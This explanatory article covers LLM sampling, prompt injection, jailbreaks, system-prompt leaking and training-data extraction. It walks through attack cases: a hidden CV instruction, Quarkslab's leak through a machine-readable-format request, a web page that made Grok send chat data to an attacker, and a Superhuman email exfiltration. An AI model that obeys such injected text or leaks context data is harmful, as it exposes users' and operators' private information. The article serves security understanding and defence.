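# Prompt injection, training-data extraction and the problem of defending models whose answers vary

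## How a deployed language model turns a prompt into an answer

A large language model is a program that generates text, and companies offer such models to the public as chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The models learn from enormous collections of text, much of it copied from the web, and occasionally reproduce a piece of that text exactly. The same prompt can produce a stranger's name, telephone number and email address for one user and nothing of the kind for the next. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that ChatGPT could print a person's email signature, including contact details, in response to a prompt that triggered such copying only some of the time. The company's staff can therefore try a prompt, see a harmless answer and wrongly conclude that the prompt is harmless.

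### Tokens and next-token probabilities

A model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. A token is about four characters, and 100 tokens are roughly 60 to 80 words, according to Google's developer documentation page *Content generation parameters*. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Llama 1, which Meta released in 2023, has 32,000 of them, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026).

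Given some text, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to 1, which gives a probability distribution over the next token. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the token "Paris" gets probability 0.92 after the words "The capital of France is". The remaining 0.08 is spread over all the other tokens in the vocabulary, most of which would make no sense there.

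Software then picks one token from the distribution. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes how this step repeats. The chosen token is added to the end of the text, the model computes new probabilities for the longer text, and the software picks again, until it picks a special stop token or the answer reaches a maximum length. In the standard procedure, tokens are not revised once they are chosen, so an early choice affects every later one.

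Since each token depends on those before it, the probability of a whole passage is a product:

$$P(t_1, t_2, \dots, t_n) = P(t_1) \times P(t_2 \mid t_1) \times \dots \times P(t_n \mid t_1, \dots, t_{n-1})$$

Here $P(t_2 \mid t_1)$ means the probability of the second token given the first, and every probability is also conditional on the user's prompt. The product of these probabilities shrinks quickly as a passage gets longer. If each token in a fifty-token passage, about the length of a full email signature, has probability 0.9 given the earlier ones, the chance of the complete passage is 0.9 to the fiftieth power, or about half of one per cent. The model would produce the whole passage only about once in two hundred runs, even though each token is likely. If each probability were 0.99, the chance would be about 61 per cent, so a modest change in the per-token probabilities can make a rare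 passage common.

### Greedy choice, sampling and temperature

The answer depends on how the software picks each token from the distribution. The simplest rule, greedy choice, always takes the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt gets the same answer every time. But because it considers only one token at a time, it can miss a more probable sequence. Suppose the first token can be A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4, and the best next token has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy choice takes A and ends with a pair of probability 0.30, though the best pair beginning with B has probability 0.36. Greedy text also tends to be flat, and it can fall into loops because a likely phrase, once written, often makes its own repetition likely.

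Most chatbots therefore use sampling: the software chooses each next token at random, according to the probabilities. A token with probability 0.2 comes up in about one run in five. The temperature, written $T$, is a setting that flattens or sharpens the distribution before the draw. The softmax formula with temperature, as *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) gives it in slightly different notation, is

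$$P_T(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and the sum in the denominator runs over all the tokens in the vocabulary.

An invented example with a vocabulary of three tokens shows the effect of temperature. The text so far is "The shop opens at", and the candidates are "nine", "eight" and "noon", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the probabilities. At temperature 0.5 the scores double to 4, 2 and 0, and their exponentials are 54.60, 7.39 and 1.00, which add up to 62.99.

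| Next token | Score | Probability at temperature 0.5 | Probability at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nine | 2 | 0.867 | 0.665 |
| eight | 1 | 0.117 | 0.245 |
| noon | 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 |

Greedy choice would produce "nine" every time. Sampling would produce "noon" about 90 times in 1,000 runs at temperature 1, and about 16 times at temperature 0.5. If "noon" were the first word of something the operator never wanted to publish, the lower temperature would make that output rarer but still possible. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) states that every token has a positive probability at any temperature above zero. This is mathematically correct, but the probability can be too small to matter. At temperature 0.1, the chance of "noon" is about two in a billion, which no operator needs to worry about. Operators should worry about outcomes that are too rare to show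 up in a handful of trials but common enough to show up among millions of users.

As the temperature approaches zero, the probability concentrates on the single most likely token. By convention, a temperature of zero means always choosing that token, which is called greedy decoding, although Google warns that a small amount of variation can remain even then. A very high temperature makes all tokens nearly equally likely, and the text becomes nonsense.

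Two other settings exclude the least likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and draws from those. With k equal to 2 in the example at temperature 1, "noon" is excluded, "nine" rises to 0.731 and "eight" to 0.269. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total. In Google's example, the tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the total is 0.5, so only the first two are kept. Both settings remove unlikely, senseless tokens but not unwanted tokens that rank near the top. When a model has memorized a passage, the next word of that passage may well be the top-ranked token.

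### From web text to chat assistant

The scores come from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The first and longest phase of training, pre-training, uses billions to trillions of tokens of text. Much of this text is scraped, meaning that programs collected it automatically from web pages. The Pile, a public collection used to train several open models, holds 400 gigabytes of Wikipedia articles, computer code, general web pages and other material. Companies keep the training text of their commercial models secret. Nasr and colleagues presume that they do so partly to protect their data-collection methods and partly because the text includes private or licensed material.

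In pre-training, the model's only task is to predict the next token. The model produces its distribution, and the training software compares this with the token that actually came next in the document. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, and the average penalty over many tokens is the cross-entropy loss. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes this loss as a measure of how surprised the model is by the real next token. In the example at temperature 1, the penalty would be 0.41 if the document continued with "nine" and 2.41 if it continued with "noon". The software then adjusts the weights so that the penalty would be slightly smaller next time. The procedure does not distinguish a fact worth learning from a private telephone number. If a document contains somebody's address, training raises the probability of that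 exact address in that context, as it does for the rest of the text.

A model that has only been pre-trained continues whatever text it is given. It will extend the opening of a news article, and it may well follow a question with more questions, as though completing an exam paper. Companies turn the model into an assistant by training it further. One method, supervised fine-tuning, trains it on example conversations in which the assistant replies well. In another, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge competing answers and the training makes the kind they prefer more probable. These methods give the model a steady conversational manner and make it much more useful.

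Chat training also changes what a user can ask the model to continue. The model receives a transcript with labelled turns and starts writing after a marker that opens the assistant's turn. If a user pastes in half a paragraph, the model will most likely reply to it rather than continue it, because the text is inside the user's message. The model still computes a distribution over the next token, using weights that come mostly from pre-training.

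In the same phase, developers train the model to decline certain requests, such as help with writing spam. Nasr and colleagues note that GPT-4 was also trained to refuse requests to extract training data. An evasive answer can make it seem that a model hasn't memorised a text when it has. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to continue a passage about the BBC's headquarters and staff, it apologised that the user had not supplied complete information and began to talk about the BBC in its own words. They later showed that the model had memorised the passage. Its first answer was evidence of how it responds to one way of asking, but not of what its weights contained.

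When the model itself writes a refusal, it generates the text token by token, like any other answer. Training makes the opening words of a refusal very likely after some prompts, but not guaranteed, so sampling can select a different opening. If the probability of that is one in a thousand, about one run in a thousand will start differently, and every later token will build on that start. This makes such refusals less reliable than a rule in ordinary software, such as a check that rejects a wrong password on every attempt.

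### What surrounds the model in a product

The user's words are only part of the model's input. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its programming interfaces, lists the kinds of message that make up a request. The application's developer writes a system prompt, which OpenAI now calls a developer message for its newer models. It contains instructions that the model should follow regardless of what the user sends. The request also includes the user's messages, which may contain images or files, and the model's earlier replies. Many products also search a database or the web and add the passages they find to the request, so that the model can use documents that weren't in its training data.

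Models also use tools through text. The application describes functions the model may call, such as a web search or a calendar. When a call seems useful, the model writes the function's name and arguments, the application runs the function, and the result goes back to the model as another message. OpenAI warns developers that the model may invent arguments the function does not have, and tells them to check the arguments before running anything. A model with tools can therefore cause actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, as well as produce unwelcome text.

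All of this material reaches the model as one long sequence. Labels mark whether each part came from the developer, the user or a tool, and training teaches the model to give the parts different authority. Like refusal, this is a learned tendency. Text in a retrieved file can also influence the answer. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive than its predecessors to instructions in the files it reads, and strongly recommends auditing those files.

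Many operators add guardrails, which are checks outside the model that screen prompts or answers. For example, OpenAI's interface offers an optional, separate moderation model that examines the request, the generated answer or both, and either reports a score or blocks the text. The response a user receives therefore depends on both the model and any guardrails, and people outside the company often cannot tell which of them produced a refusal.

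That observer has black-box access, which means they can send prompts and read answers but cannot see the model's weights or internal workings. Black-box access used to offer slightly more information and control. OpenAI's older interface can return the logarithm of each output token's probability, and lets developers set the temperature anywhere from 0 to 2. In 2023, the chat model that Nasr and colleagues attacked already lacked token probabilities, though a sister model provided them. In 2026 the large companies have restricted more of these options. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol accept neither a temperature setting nor a request for token probabilities. Google deprecated temperature, top-k and top-p in its Gemini interface on 21 July 2026 and, in *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash*, tells developers to remove them from their code. On Claude Haiku 5.5, a request that sets any of the three can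 return an error, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*.

Current models also generate reasoning tokens before the visible answer. The answer depends on these tokens too, but interfaces may show only a summary of them or nothing at all.

Without access to the model's probabilities, an outsider who wants to know how often a prompt will produce a leak has to send it many times and count the leaks. The company that runs the model can calculate the chance that a particular fifty-token passage will follow a particular text by multiplying the probabilities of the fifty tokens, even if that chance is one in a million.

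## What prompt injection is and how it steers a model's output

Prompt injection is input written to make a model follow the writer's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. For example, a company writes a program that prompts a model to score whether a CV meets a job's requirements, then adds the text of each candidate's CV. One candidate puts an instruction in the file, invisible to a human reader, to approve the CV for interview. If the model follows it, the candidate has made the company's decision without access to the company's systems.

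The example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). David C blames the way developers build such applications. They join their own instructions and someone else's text into one prompt, then rely on the answer as if the model had kept the two apart. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and covers attacks that exploit this mistake.

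### Why a model can mistake data for a command

The model receives the operator's instructions and the CV as one sequence of tokens, so a line hidden in the CV can change the scores for the next token just as the instructions do.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model has to end its assessment with either "reject" or "approve". The candidate is weak, so "reject" scores 2 points higher than "approve", and at temperature 1 the softmax function gives "approve" a probability of 0.12. The hidden line raises the score of "approve" by 3 points, which puts it 1 point ahead and raises its probability to 0.73. If the developer has trained the model to give less weight to instructions inside documents, so that the same line adds only half a point, the probability of "approve" is 0.18. The training has removed most of the effect, but among 1,000 weak candidates who all used the trick, about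 63 more would get an interview than if none had.

The operator can't require that the CV have no effect on the scores, because a model that ignored the CV could not assess it. The CV's description of the candidate has to affect the scores, but any instructions in it must not. Telling a report of ten years of experience from an instruction to offer an interview depends on their meaning, and only the model can do that, using the same weights that the attacker is trying to exploit.

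The labels that mark who supplied each part of the sequence help somewhat. Ordinary software can stop a candidate from forging the operator's label, but nothing outside the model can make the model act on that label.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Security specialists often explain prompt injection by comparing it with SQL injection, a much older attack. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A careless website builds each command by pasting whatever a visitor types, such as a surname, into a line of SQL. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead can change the command, and the database will run the changed version. This may let an attacker copy or alter everything in the database. In the 2010s, such attacks led to breaches at Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government, according to the news site The Record.

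Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it, and sends the visitor's text separately as the value for the gap. The command is already fixed, so the database treats the text as a surname and never as a command, however many variations an attacker tries.

David C argues that nobody can separate instructions from data in current language models as they can in a database. A database engine executes commands and stores data as different operations, while a language model performs one operation, predicting the next token, on everything it receives. Researchers are training models to prioritize instructions over documents and trying ways to mark which text is data, but David C sees these methods as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that lacks it. He concludes that prompt injection may never be totally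 mitigated the way SQL injection can be.

In its classification of attacks on AI, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes the lack of separate channels for data and instructions as a flaw similar to the one behind SQL injection. David C agrees that the cause is similar, since in both attacks somebody supplies data that the system acts on as a command. But he objects to the inference that a similar cause must have a similar fix, which he has seen experienced web developers make.

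David C instead suggests comparing a language model to what security specialists call a confused deputy, a program with special privileges that an outsider tricks into using them on the outsider's behalf. Developers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable" and advises companies to limit the damage that a confused model could do. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he adds, it may be the wrong place to use a language model.

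His pessimism about a cure is a judgement about how today's models work, and he does not prove that a future design could not separate the two kinds of text. It is still a good reason not to expect a patch. SQL injection had a clean technical fix, but it took what David C describes as a decade of compromises and data leaks before better defaults made it rare. Companies are now adding language models to most kinds of application, and prompt injection has no comparable fix.

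### Direct and indirect injection, jailbreaks and prompt leaking

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions. For example, a bank might instruct its chatbot to discuss only banking, and a customer might get it to write an essay on the French Revolution anyway. The bank pays for the computation and may be embarrassed by the essay, but the customer gets what they asked for.

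Indirect prompt injection places the instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page, an email or the CV in the first example. Under NIST's definition, the attacker needs to be able to change a resource that the model uses, but needs no access to the application. The user is often the victim. Somebody who asks an assistant to summarise a web page has no reason to suspect that the page contains instructions for the assistant, and may never see them.

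A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what it was safety-trained to refuse. It differs from an injection in what the attacker overrides. The prompt that produced the essay on the French Revolution overrode the bank's rule but no safety rule, so it was an injection and not a jailbreak. If a model has no operator instructions and a user gets its help with a crime through an elaborate role-play, that is only a jailbreak. One prompt can do both by overriding a company's instructions and the model's safety training.

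System-prompt leaking means getting the model to reveal the operator's instructions. Some companies treat these as trade secrets, and an attacker can use them to plan further attacks. NIST cites research in which a small, fixed set of questions recovered more than 60 per cent of the prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset. *AI Insights*, guidance that the UK government updated in March 2026, describes most commercial products as quite resilient to leaking. Both can be true, because NIST's figure comes from earlier research and covers only some of the combinations tested. The UK guidance also advises against defences that work only while the system prompt stays secret, which is sensible even if leaks are rare.

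### Rival definitions, and where training data fits

Organisations use these terms differently. The UK government's guidance describes prompt injection as the use of crafted prompts to obtain unintended responses, including information or functions the user is not entitled to, and counts prompt leaking as a form of it. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, tied prompt injection closely to jailbreaking in its 2023 description, according to the trade publication SC Media. SC Media reports that by 2025 OWASP's term covered any user prompt that alters a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. NIST groups direct injection and jailbreaks under direct prompting attacks, a broader class that includes all attacks in which the system's main user is the attacker.

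| Body | Prompt injection | Jailbreak | Getting a model to output its training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government | Crafted input that produces unintended responses or gives unauthorised access | A more comprehensive attempt to get past the model's ethical constraints and safety mechanisms | Not mentioned |
| OWASP | Any prompt that changes behaviour or output in unintended ways | Included in prompt injection | No entry of its own in the 2025 list |
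| NIST | Instructions from a user or a third party that override those of the application's designer | A direct prompting attack that gets around restrictions on output | A direct prompting attack, listed under information extraction |

The security company Malwarebytes calls prompt injection one specific way of jailbreaking, the reverse of OWASP's classification. A reader who sees a claim that a product "resists prompt injection" therefore has to find out what its maker tested.

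The UK guidance also fails to separate jailbreaking from prompt injection. It describes jailbreaking as an attempt to gain "access to the model's internal workings" and prompt injection as an attempt to manipulate the model's output. But successful jailbreaks generally produce output too, such as instructions that the model should have withheld, and they don't give the user access to its weights or code. The techniques that the guidance lists under jailbreaking, including role-play and layered instructions, are also ways of writing prompts.

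Training-data extraction is particularly hard to classify. Suppose a user gets a chatbot to print a stranger's telephone number that it memorised in training. The user was not entitled to the number, so by the UK definition this looks like prompt injection. But the number came from the model's weights, which are part of its internal workings, so the same guidance could equally support calling it a jailbreak.

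OWASP's definition is broad enough to count it as an injection, since the prompt produced output that nobody intended. The leaked number also seems to belong under a separate entry in OWASP's list, Sensitive Information Disclosure. Fluid Attacks' *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* reproduces the 2025 list, which ranks prompt injection first, disclosure second and System Prompt Leakage seventh. The 2026 edition, dated 3 August, keeps injection first and disclosure second, according to the vendor Respan. The list includes both a cause (injection) and an effect (disclosure), so one incident can fall under both. NIST's arrangement is the clearest of the three, because it gives training-data extraction its own category and doesn't require the attacker to override anybody's instructions.

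Extraction describes what comes out of the model, while injection and jailbreaking describe what the attacker overrides to get it. If a model that has only had pre-training continues a passage from a news article with a memorised paragraph, that is extraction but neither injection nor a jailbreak, because the model was trained to continue text. If the developer has trained the model to refuse requests for training data, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, a prompt that gets past the refusal is also a jailbreak. If an operator's system prompt forbids the assistant to quote from books, a user who gets it to do so has carried out an injection. A company that tests only whether outsiders can override its instructions will miss extraction that requires no override.

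### What an attacker can take

An unexpected answer may reveal text that the model memorised in training, or secrets that someone put in its context (the sequence of tokens it is currently working on). It may also trigger an action that the user never wanted. NIST groups attacks by the attacker's goal, and its privacy category covers leaks from both training data and context. It is still useful to distinguish these two kinds of leak because they need different fixes.

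Memorised text is stored in the model's weights, which all its users share. A stranger may therefore be able to obtain a person's details, and a chatbot's operator can't delete them from a model that another company trained. Secrets in the context belong to one application or conversation. The operator put them there, or allowed a search or a tool to do so, and can stop adding them or allowing them in. However, NIST notes that a user can sometimes get rows of a database, or the text of a document meant only to be summarised, from the context simply by asking.

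The security company Quarkslab tested a support assistant for a customer before it was open to the public, and got it to reveal secrets of this kind. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes more than 200 attempts to make the assistant reveal information about itself. The first 129 failed. They ranged from disguised questions to false records of the software's activity, but all were requests for the assistant to talk about itself.

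The testers then changed their approach and asked for the answer to an ordinary question in a machine-readable format instead of prose. The first such attempt failed, but the second, attempt 131 overall, produced a leak. Over the following attempts, the assistant revealed its tool calls, retrieved documents, its safety classifier's verdicts and internal procedures for support staff, but it never revealed its system prompt.

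El Yadini explains that the assistant was protected by an instruction in the system prompt, which applied to the question, not the answer. A question about an insurance claim is harmless, so the instruction gave no reason to refuse it. But in the new format, the answer was the raw output of the tool that had looked up the claim. This fits how models generate text. A model answering in prose has to put the tool's result into new sentences, and will usually leave out details that a customer doesn't need. When the user asks for a machine-readable format and the context already contains a block of machine-readable text, the model is very likely to copy that block.

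El Yadini demonstrates the leak on a replica, a fictional health insurer's assistant built around OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, because the customer's details are confidential and Quarkslab did not know which model the customer used. The replica is simpler than the original, and he says it shows how the leak works, not how often it succeeds. He also concludes that filtering the assistant's output is the only reliable fix, which seems too strong. The assistant needed the details of a claim to answer questions about it, but it is hard to see why it needed the safety classifier's verdicts, and it couldn't have copied them if they hadn't been in its context.

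Once a model can use tools, an attacker may be able to control its actions. David C's rule of thumb is that the worst case is the same as giving the attacker direct access to those tools. For example, Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes a web page with instructions that the guardrails of Grok, xAI's chatbot, did not catch. When a user asked Grok to summarise the page, Grok followed the instructions and sent the user's chat data to the attacker. The user saw no warning and did not have to click on anything.

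The user's data was in Grok's context, as the insurer's documents were in the context of Quarkslab's replica, but it left by a different route. Quarkslab's testers were the users, so they could read the secrets in the assistant's reply. An attacker who writes a malicious web page never sees the reply, so the attack works only if the model can also send data out. Without that ability, Grok might still have written a misleading summary, but the chat data would not have leaked.

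Adversa AI sells protection against such attacks and was reporting its own finding, but it tested the public version of Grok and notified xAI in June 2026. It could still reproduce the attack on 19 August. It also used the same technique on Google's Gemini, typing the instructions directly, and obtained material that Gemini normally refuses to produce, which made the attack both a direct injection and a jailbreak. The technique's success rate against Gemini fell sharply over the summer, but not to zero.

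In January 2026 the software developer Simon Willison drew attention to an attack similar to the one on Grok, this time on Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, instructions in one malicious email led the assistant to send the attacker the contents of dozens of others, including financial, legal and medical messages. The underlying fault was a rule that let the program load images from a Google address, through which data could be sent out. Superhuman issued a fix. Correcting a rule like that blocks one route for stolen data, even if the model remains just as susceptible to instructions in an email.

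Attackers can also use injected text to disable a tool instead of misusing it. NIST describes demonstrations in which hidden instructions told a chatbot it was not allowed to search the web, or gave it a slow task to complete before answering. No data leaks, but the user gets worse service and may not know why.

### Leaks that do not involve the model's answers

Secrets in a prompt can also escape without any attack on a model. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports an experiment by Dragos, an industrial security company. Between July and November 2026, his team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained canaries, planted secrets that raise an alarm when somebody uses them. According to Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, these included web links and working keys to empty accounts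 at Amazon's cloud service. Each secret appeared in only one request, so if somebody later used it, the team knew which route that request had taken, and it traced about 2,000 routes altogether, according to McDaniel (2026), in *Dragos Canary Study*.

The canaries exposed break-ins at three companies that run models for others. None knew of the theft until Dragos told them, although the earliest breach dated from mid-July. In the largest breach, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred keys, and began testing some of them within hours. Real customers' requests were passing through the same systems, so the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

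Other leaks required no break-in, because a prompt may pass through several intermediaries on its way to a model, and each can read all of it. McDaniel mentions one intermediary that forwarded requests to a marketplace it hadn't disclosed, and a seller that added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. That seller could do what a prompt injector does without hiding anything in a web page. One AI laboratory followed the planted links in roughly two-thirds of the prompts that carried a request for "zero data retention", a setting that is supposed to stop companies from keeping what customers send.

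OpenRouter, a large intermediary that passes customers' requests to many model providers, describes its response in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It removed three providers from its service and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (the addresses it sends requests to), some only as a precaution. It found no breach of its own systems and is adapting Dragos's method for regular checks.

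These secrets did not come from a model's weights. Each key appeared in one request, and thieves were trying some of them within hours. That is far too soon for a company to have trained a new model on the prompts and released it. Nobody had to trick a model into repeating the secrets either, so better refusals would have made no difference. A tester who sent prompts and studied the answers would have found nothing wrong.

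Researchers can also plant canaries, which are artificial, easily recognised passages, in training text. If a model later produces a canary in a conversation that doesn't contain it, and the passage is too long to guess, it almost certainly came from the weights. NIST credits Nicholas Carlini and colleagues with the first practical demonstration of training-data extraction from a generative language model, which used canaries.

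## What it means for a model to have memorised its training data

Most memorised text is harder to identify than a canary because nobody planted it. Someone who sees an email signature like the one ChatGPT printed for Nasr and colleagues needs a way to tell whether the model copied it or made it up.

A model has memorised a piece of training text if its weights encode that text so that some prompt will make the model reproduce it. Memorising text differs from knowing a fact. Thousands of documents state in different words that Paris is the capital of France, and a model that gives the right answer need not be repeating any one of them. If the model prints a paragraph about Paris word for word from one particular guidebook, it has memorised that paragraph. A paraphrase is weaker evidence of memorisation, because the model could have learned the same content from other books.

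A model can also match a training document by luck. Suppose a model that never saw a passage would give each token in it a probability of 0.3, given the earlier ones. The chance of producing five consecutive tokens of the passage is 0.3 to the fifth power, or about one in 400, so short matches will often occur by accident. For fifty tokens, the chance is about one in $10^{26}$, which is too small for luck to be a believable explanation.

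### Discoverable and extractable text

The usual test for memorisation, called discoverable extraction, requires a copy of the training data. The tester takes a passage of 100 tokens from the data, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50 (30 or 40 words). *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the most common measure. Some researchers have used openings of up to 500 tokens, and others have shortened both the opening and the continuation to 32. AI companies routinely publish these extraction rates when they release a model, but two companies' rates are comparable only if they used the same lengths.

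Most testers use greedy choice, which takes little compute because each passage needs only one answer, but it misses some memorised text. Hayes and colleagues give an example from Pythia 12B, an open model trained on the Pile. Greedy choice reproduced the first 36 tokens of the continuation. The true next token was the model's second choice, so greedy choice took a different one and never returned to the original text. With sampling, the model had a 16 per cent chance of producing the whole continuation. The researchers propose a version of the test that allows for repeated attempts.

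The test can also find text that no outsider could obtain. The tester has the training data and so knows the true opening, but a stranger who wants to extract somebody's telephone number from a model may not know which fifty tokens came before it. Chen and Shokri, in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* (2026), point out that an attacker might get the opening from a partly leaked document, or from one whose owner blacked out the personal details. An attacker without an opening can only generate a lot of text and search it for anything that looks memorised.

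Text is extractable if an outsider can get it with the knowledge and access they actually have. With a chatbot, this also depends on any guardrails and on the model's later training, which kept ChatGPT from simply continuing the passage about the BBC. A company therefore can't judge its risk from a single figure. A discoverable rate leaves out memorised passages that greedy decoding misses, and it includes passages whose openings no attacker has.

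### Why models memorise

Large language models can leak their training data even when they do well on new text. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed this in 2021 by extracting training text from GPT-2, a model that OpenAI had released two years earlier. Researchers had thought such leaks unlikely because they associated them with overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. According to Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine's *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025), a later study by Carlini and colleagues found that memorisation rises with model size, the number of times a passage occurs in the training data, and the length of the opening that the tester supplies. Those early models were far smaller than today's, so their extraction rates are out of date, but there are good reasons to expect the same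 three effects in newer models.

Repetition matters because training on each copy of a passage adjusts the weights again towards the same tokens in the same order. A larger model has more weights, so it can probably fit the peculiarities of one passage with less harm to its other predictions. Chen and Shokri found the same effect of size in the Pythia family.

The length of the opening works differently, because it does not change what is in the weights. Thousands of letters begin by thanking the reader for an enquiry, so many continuations are plausible after those words. Fifty tokens that include a name and a date may fit only one letter in the training data. A longer opening therefore helps a tester find text that the model has already memorised.

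A model can memorise a passage that appears only once in its training data. Al Sahili and colleagues tested GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small open model, on 1,000 passages that each appear only once in the Pile. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage, sampled 20 continuations and kept the one with the highest probability under the model. With the best sampling method, this continuation matched the original exactly for about half of the passages. The passages came from a benchmark built for an extraction contest, so the result does not mean that the model memorised half of the Pile. But it shows that removing repeated passages from the training data would not prevent all memorisation.

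Researchers call a text k-eidetic if a model has memorised it and it appears in at most k training examples. A low k is usually worse for privacy, because a telephone number that appears on one page is more likely to be secret than a text that appears on thousands.

In 2020 the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman gave a theoretical reason why an accurate model may have to memorise. A program that learns to identify birds from labelled photographs might have just one photograph of a certain rare species. If it ignores that photograph as an oddity, it will probably misidentify the next bird of that species. But it can't tell whether a lone photograph shows a rare species or a mislabelled common bird, so to do well on rare species it has to memorise the labels of both kinds of photograph. Feldman proved that when rare cases make up enough of the data, a learner that doesn't memorise them will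 make more errors than one that does.

His proof concerns labels and applies less directly to exact wording. It implies that a language model may benefit from storing a fact found in only one document, such as which river a village lies on, but the model could store that fact without storing the sentence. Gavin Brown and colleagues went further in 2021, proving that for some specially constructed tasks, any accurate learner must retain nearly all the information in many of its examples, including irrelevant details. Neither proof shows how much text a commercial chatbot has to memorise to be useful.

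### Evidence when the training data are secret

Outsiders can't check a chatbot's answer against training data that the company keeps secret, so Nasr and colleagues gathered about nine terabytes of public web text and counted an answer as memorised if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched text in that collection. If a model exactly reproduces 50 consecutive tokens from a page that was online before the model was trained, the page or a copy of it was almost certainly in the training data. The method misses memorised text that is absent from the collection, so it tends to undercount.

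An exact match proves little if the text is predictable. A model can write out the whole numbers from 1 to 50 without having memorised any particular page that lists them. Carlini and colleagues therefore compared the probability a model gave a text with how much an ordinary compression program could shrink it. A list of numbers or a repeated slogan shrinks a lot, so a high probability is expected. If a text hardly shrinks and the model still gives it a high probability, memorisation is the more likely explanation. The investigator must also check that the chatbot did not search the web, because it could then have copied the text from its context.

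Another check compares older texts with control texts, which are of the same kind but were published after the model's training ended. The investigator gives the model the openings of both. If the model often continues the older texts exactly but never does so with the control texts, skill at guessing how such texts continue does not explain the exact matches.

When researchers compare texts that were in a model's training data with texts that were not, the two groups must be similar in other respects. They learned this from work on membership inference, the attempt to decide whether a given text was in the training data, usually from the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens. Some methods seemed to work well on benchmarks such as one that used Wikipedia articles from before and after a model's training. But Al Sahili and colleagues cite a study by Meeus and others, who sorted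 the texts in widely used benchmarks almost perfectly with a program that looked only at which words they contained, without using the model. Articles from different years cover different events, and the program could detect this from their words. When Duan and colleagues drew both groups from the Pile, the methods often did little better than chance, although critics replied that this made the groups unnaturally alike.

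Exact reproduction is much stronger evidence of memorisation than a membership score, because differences in vocabulary affect it less. Unfamiliar names might make newer articles harder to continue, but they can't explain how a model reproduces fifty tokens of an older one. Al Sahili and colleagues also tried using membership inference to choose the true continuation from the 20 candidates, and the best methods barely improved on picking the most probable one.

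### Hard cases and near copies

A short text can be good evidence of memorisation if nobody could have predicted it. Suppose a chatbot prints a person's name with a ten-digit telephone number. If the number reaches a stranger, that does not show memorisation, because if one in ten possible numbers is in use, one invented number in ten will reach somebody. If the number belongs to the person named, the evidence is far stronger, because a random ten-digit number would be right only once in ten billion attempts.

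A model can reproduce a stock phrase such as "terms and conditions apply" exactly, and the phrase appears thousands of times in its training data, but it belongs to no particular document and contains no information about anyone. Requiring fifty matching tokens before counting text as memorised excludes most such phrases, but not long standard texts such as software licences, which a model may have memorised without harm to anybody.

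A passage with a few changed words fails the exact test, though most readers would call it a copy. Some researchers therefore count the edits, meaning the characters that one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's output into the training text. A common similarity score is

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of edits}}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

Google counted a text as approximately memorised by its Gemini 2.5 models if its similarity score was above 0.9. A 200-character passage with ten replaced characters scores 0.95, so it would count.

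Barbero, Gu and colleagues reported in *Extracting alignment data in open models* (October 2025) that string matching, even when it allows for edits, finds at most a tenth of the memorised alignment data. They studied OLMo 2, an open model whose developers publish its training data, including 939,000 example conversations from supervised fine-tuning. They started the model at the point in a transcript where a user's message would begin, so that it wrote both the question and the answer. They then looked for the closest match to each output in the fine-tuning data. Hardly any of the 100,000 outputs had a string-similarity score above 0.9.

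They then generated a million outputs and compared them with the same data using an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. By their conservative estimate, this found at least ten times as much memorised text. In one output, the model posed a multiple-choice sum that also appears in the training data, with the same correct answer (5184) but different wrong ones. The edit score was 0.70, so the usual threshold would have excluded it, but the embedding score was 0.99. It looks like a copy, particularly because both worked solutions misprint 12 cubed as "(12)3".

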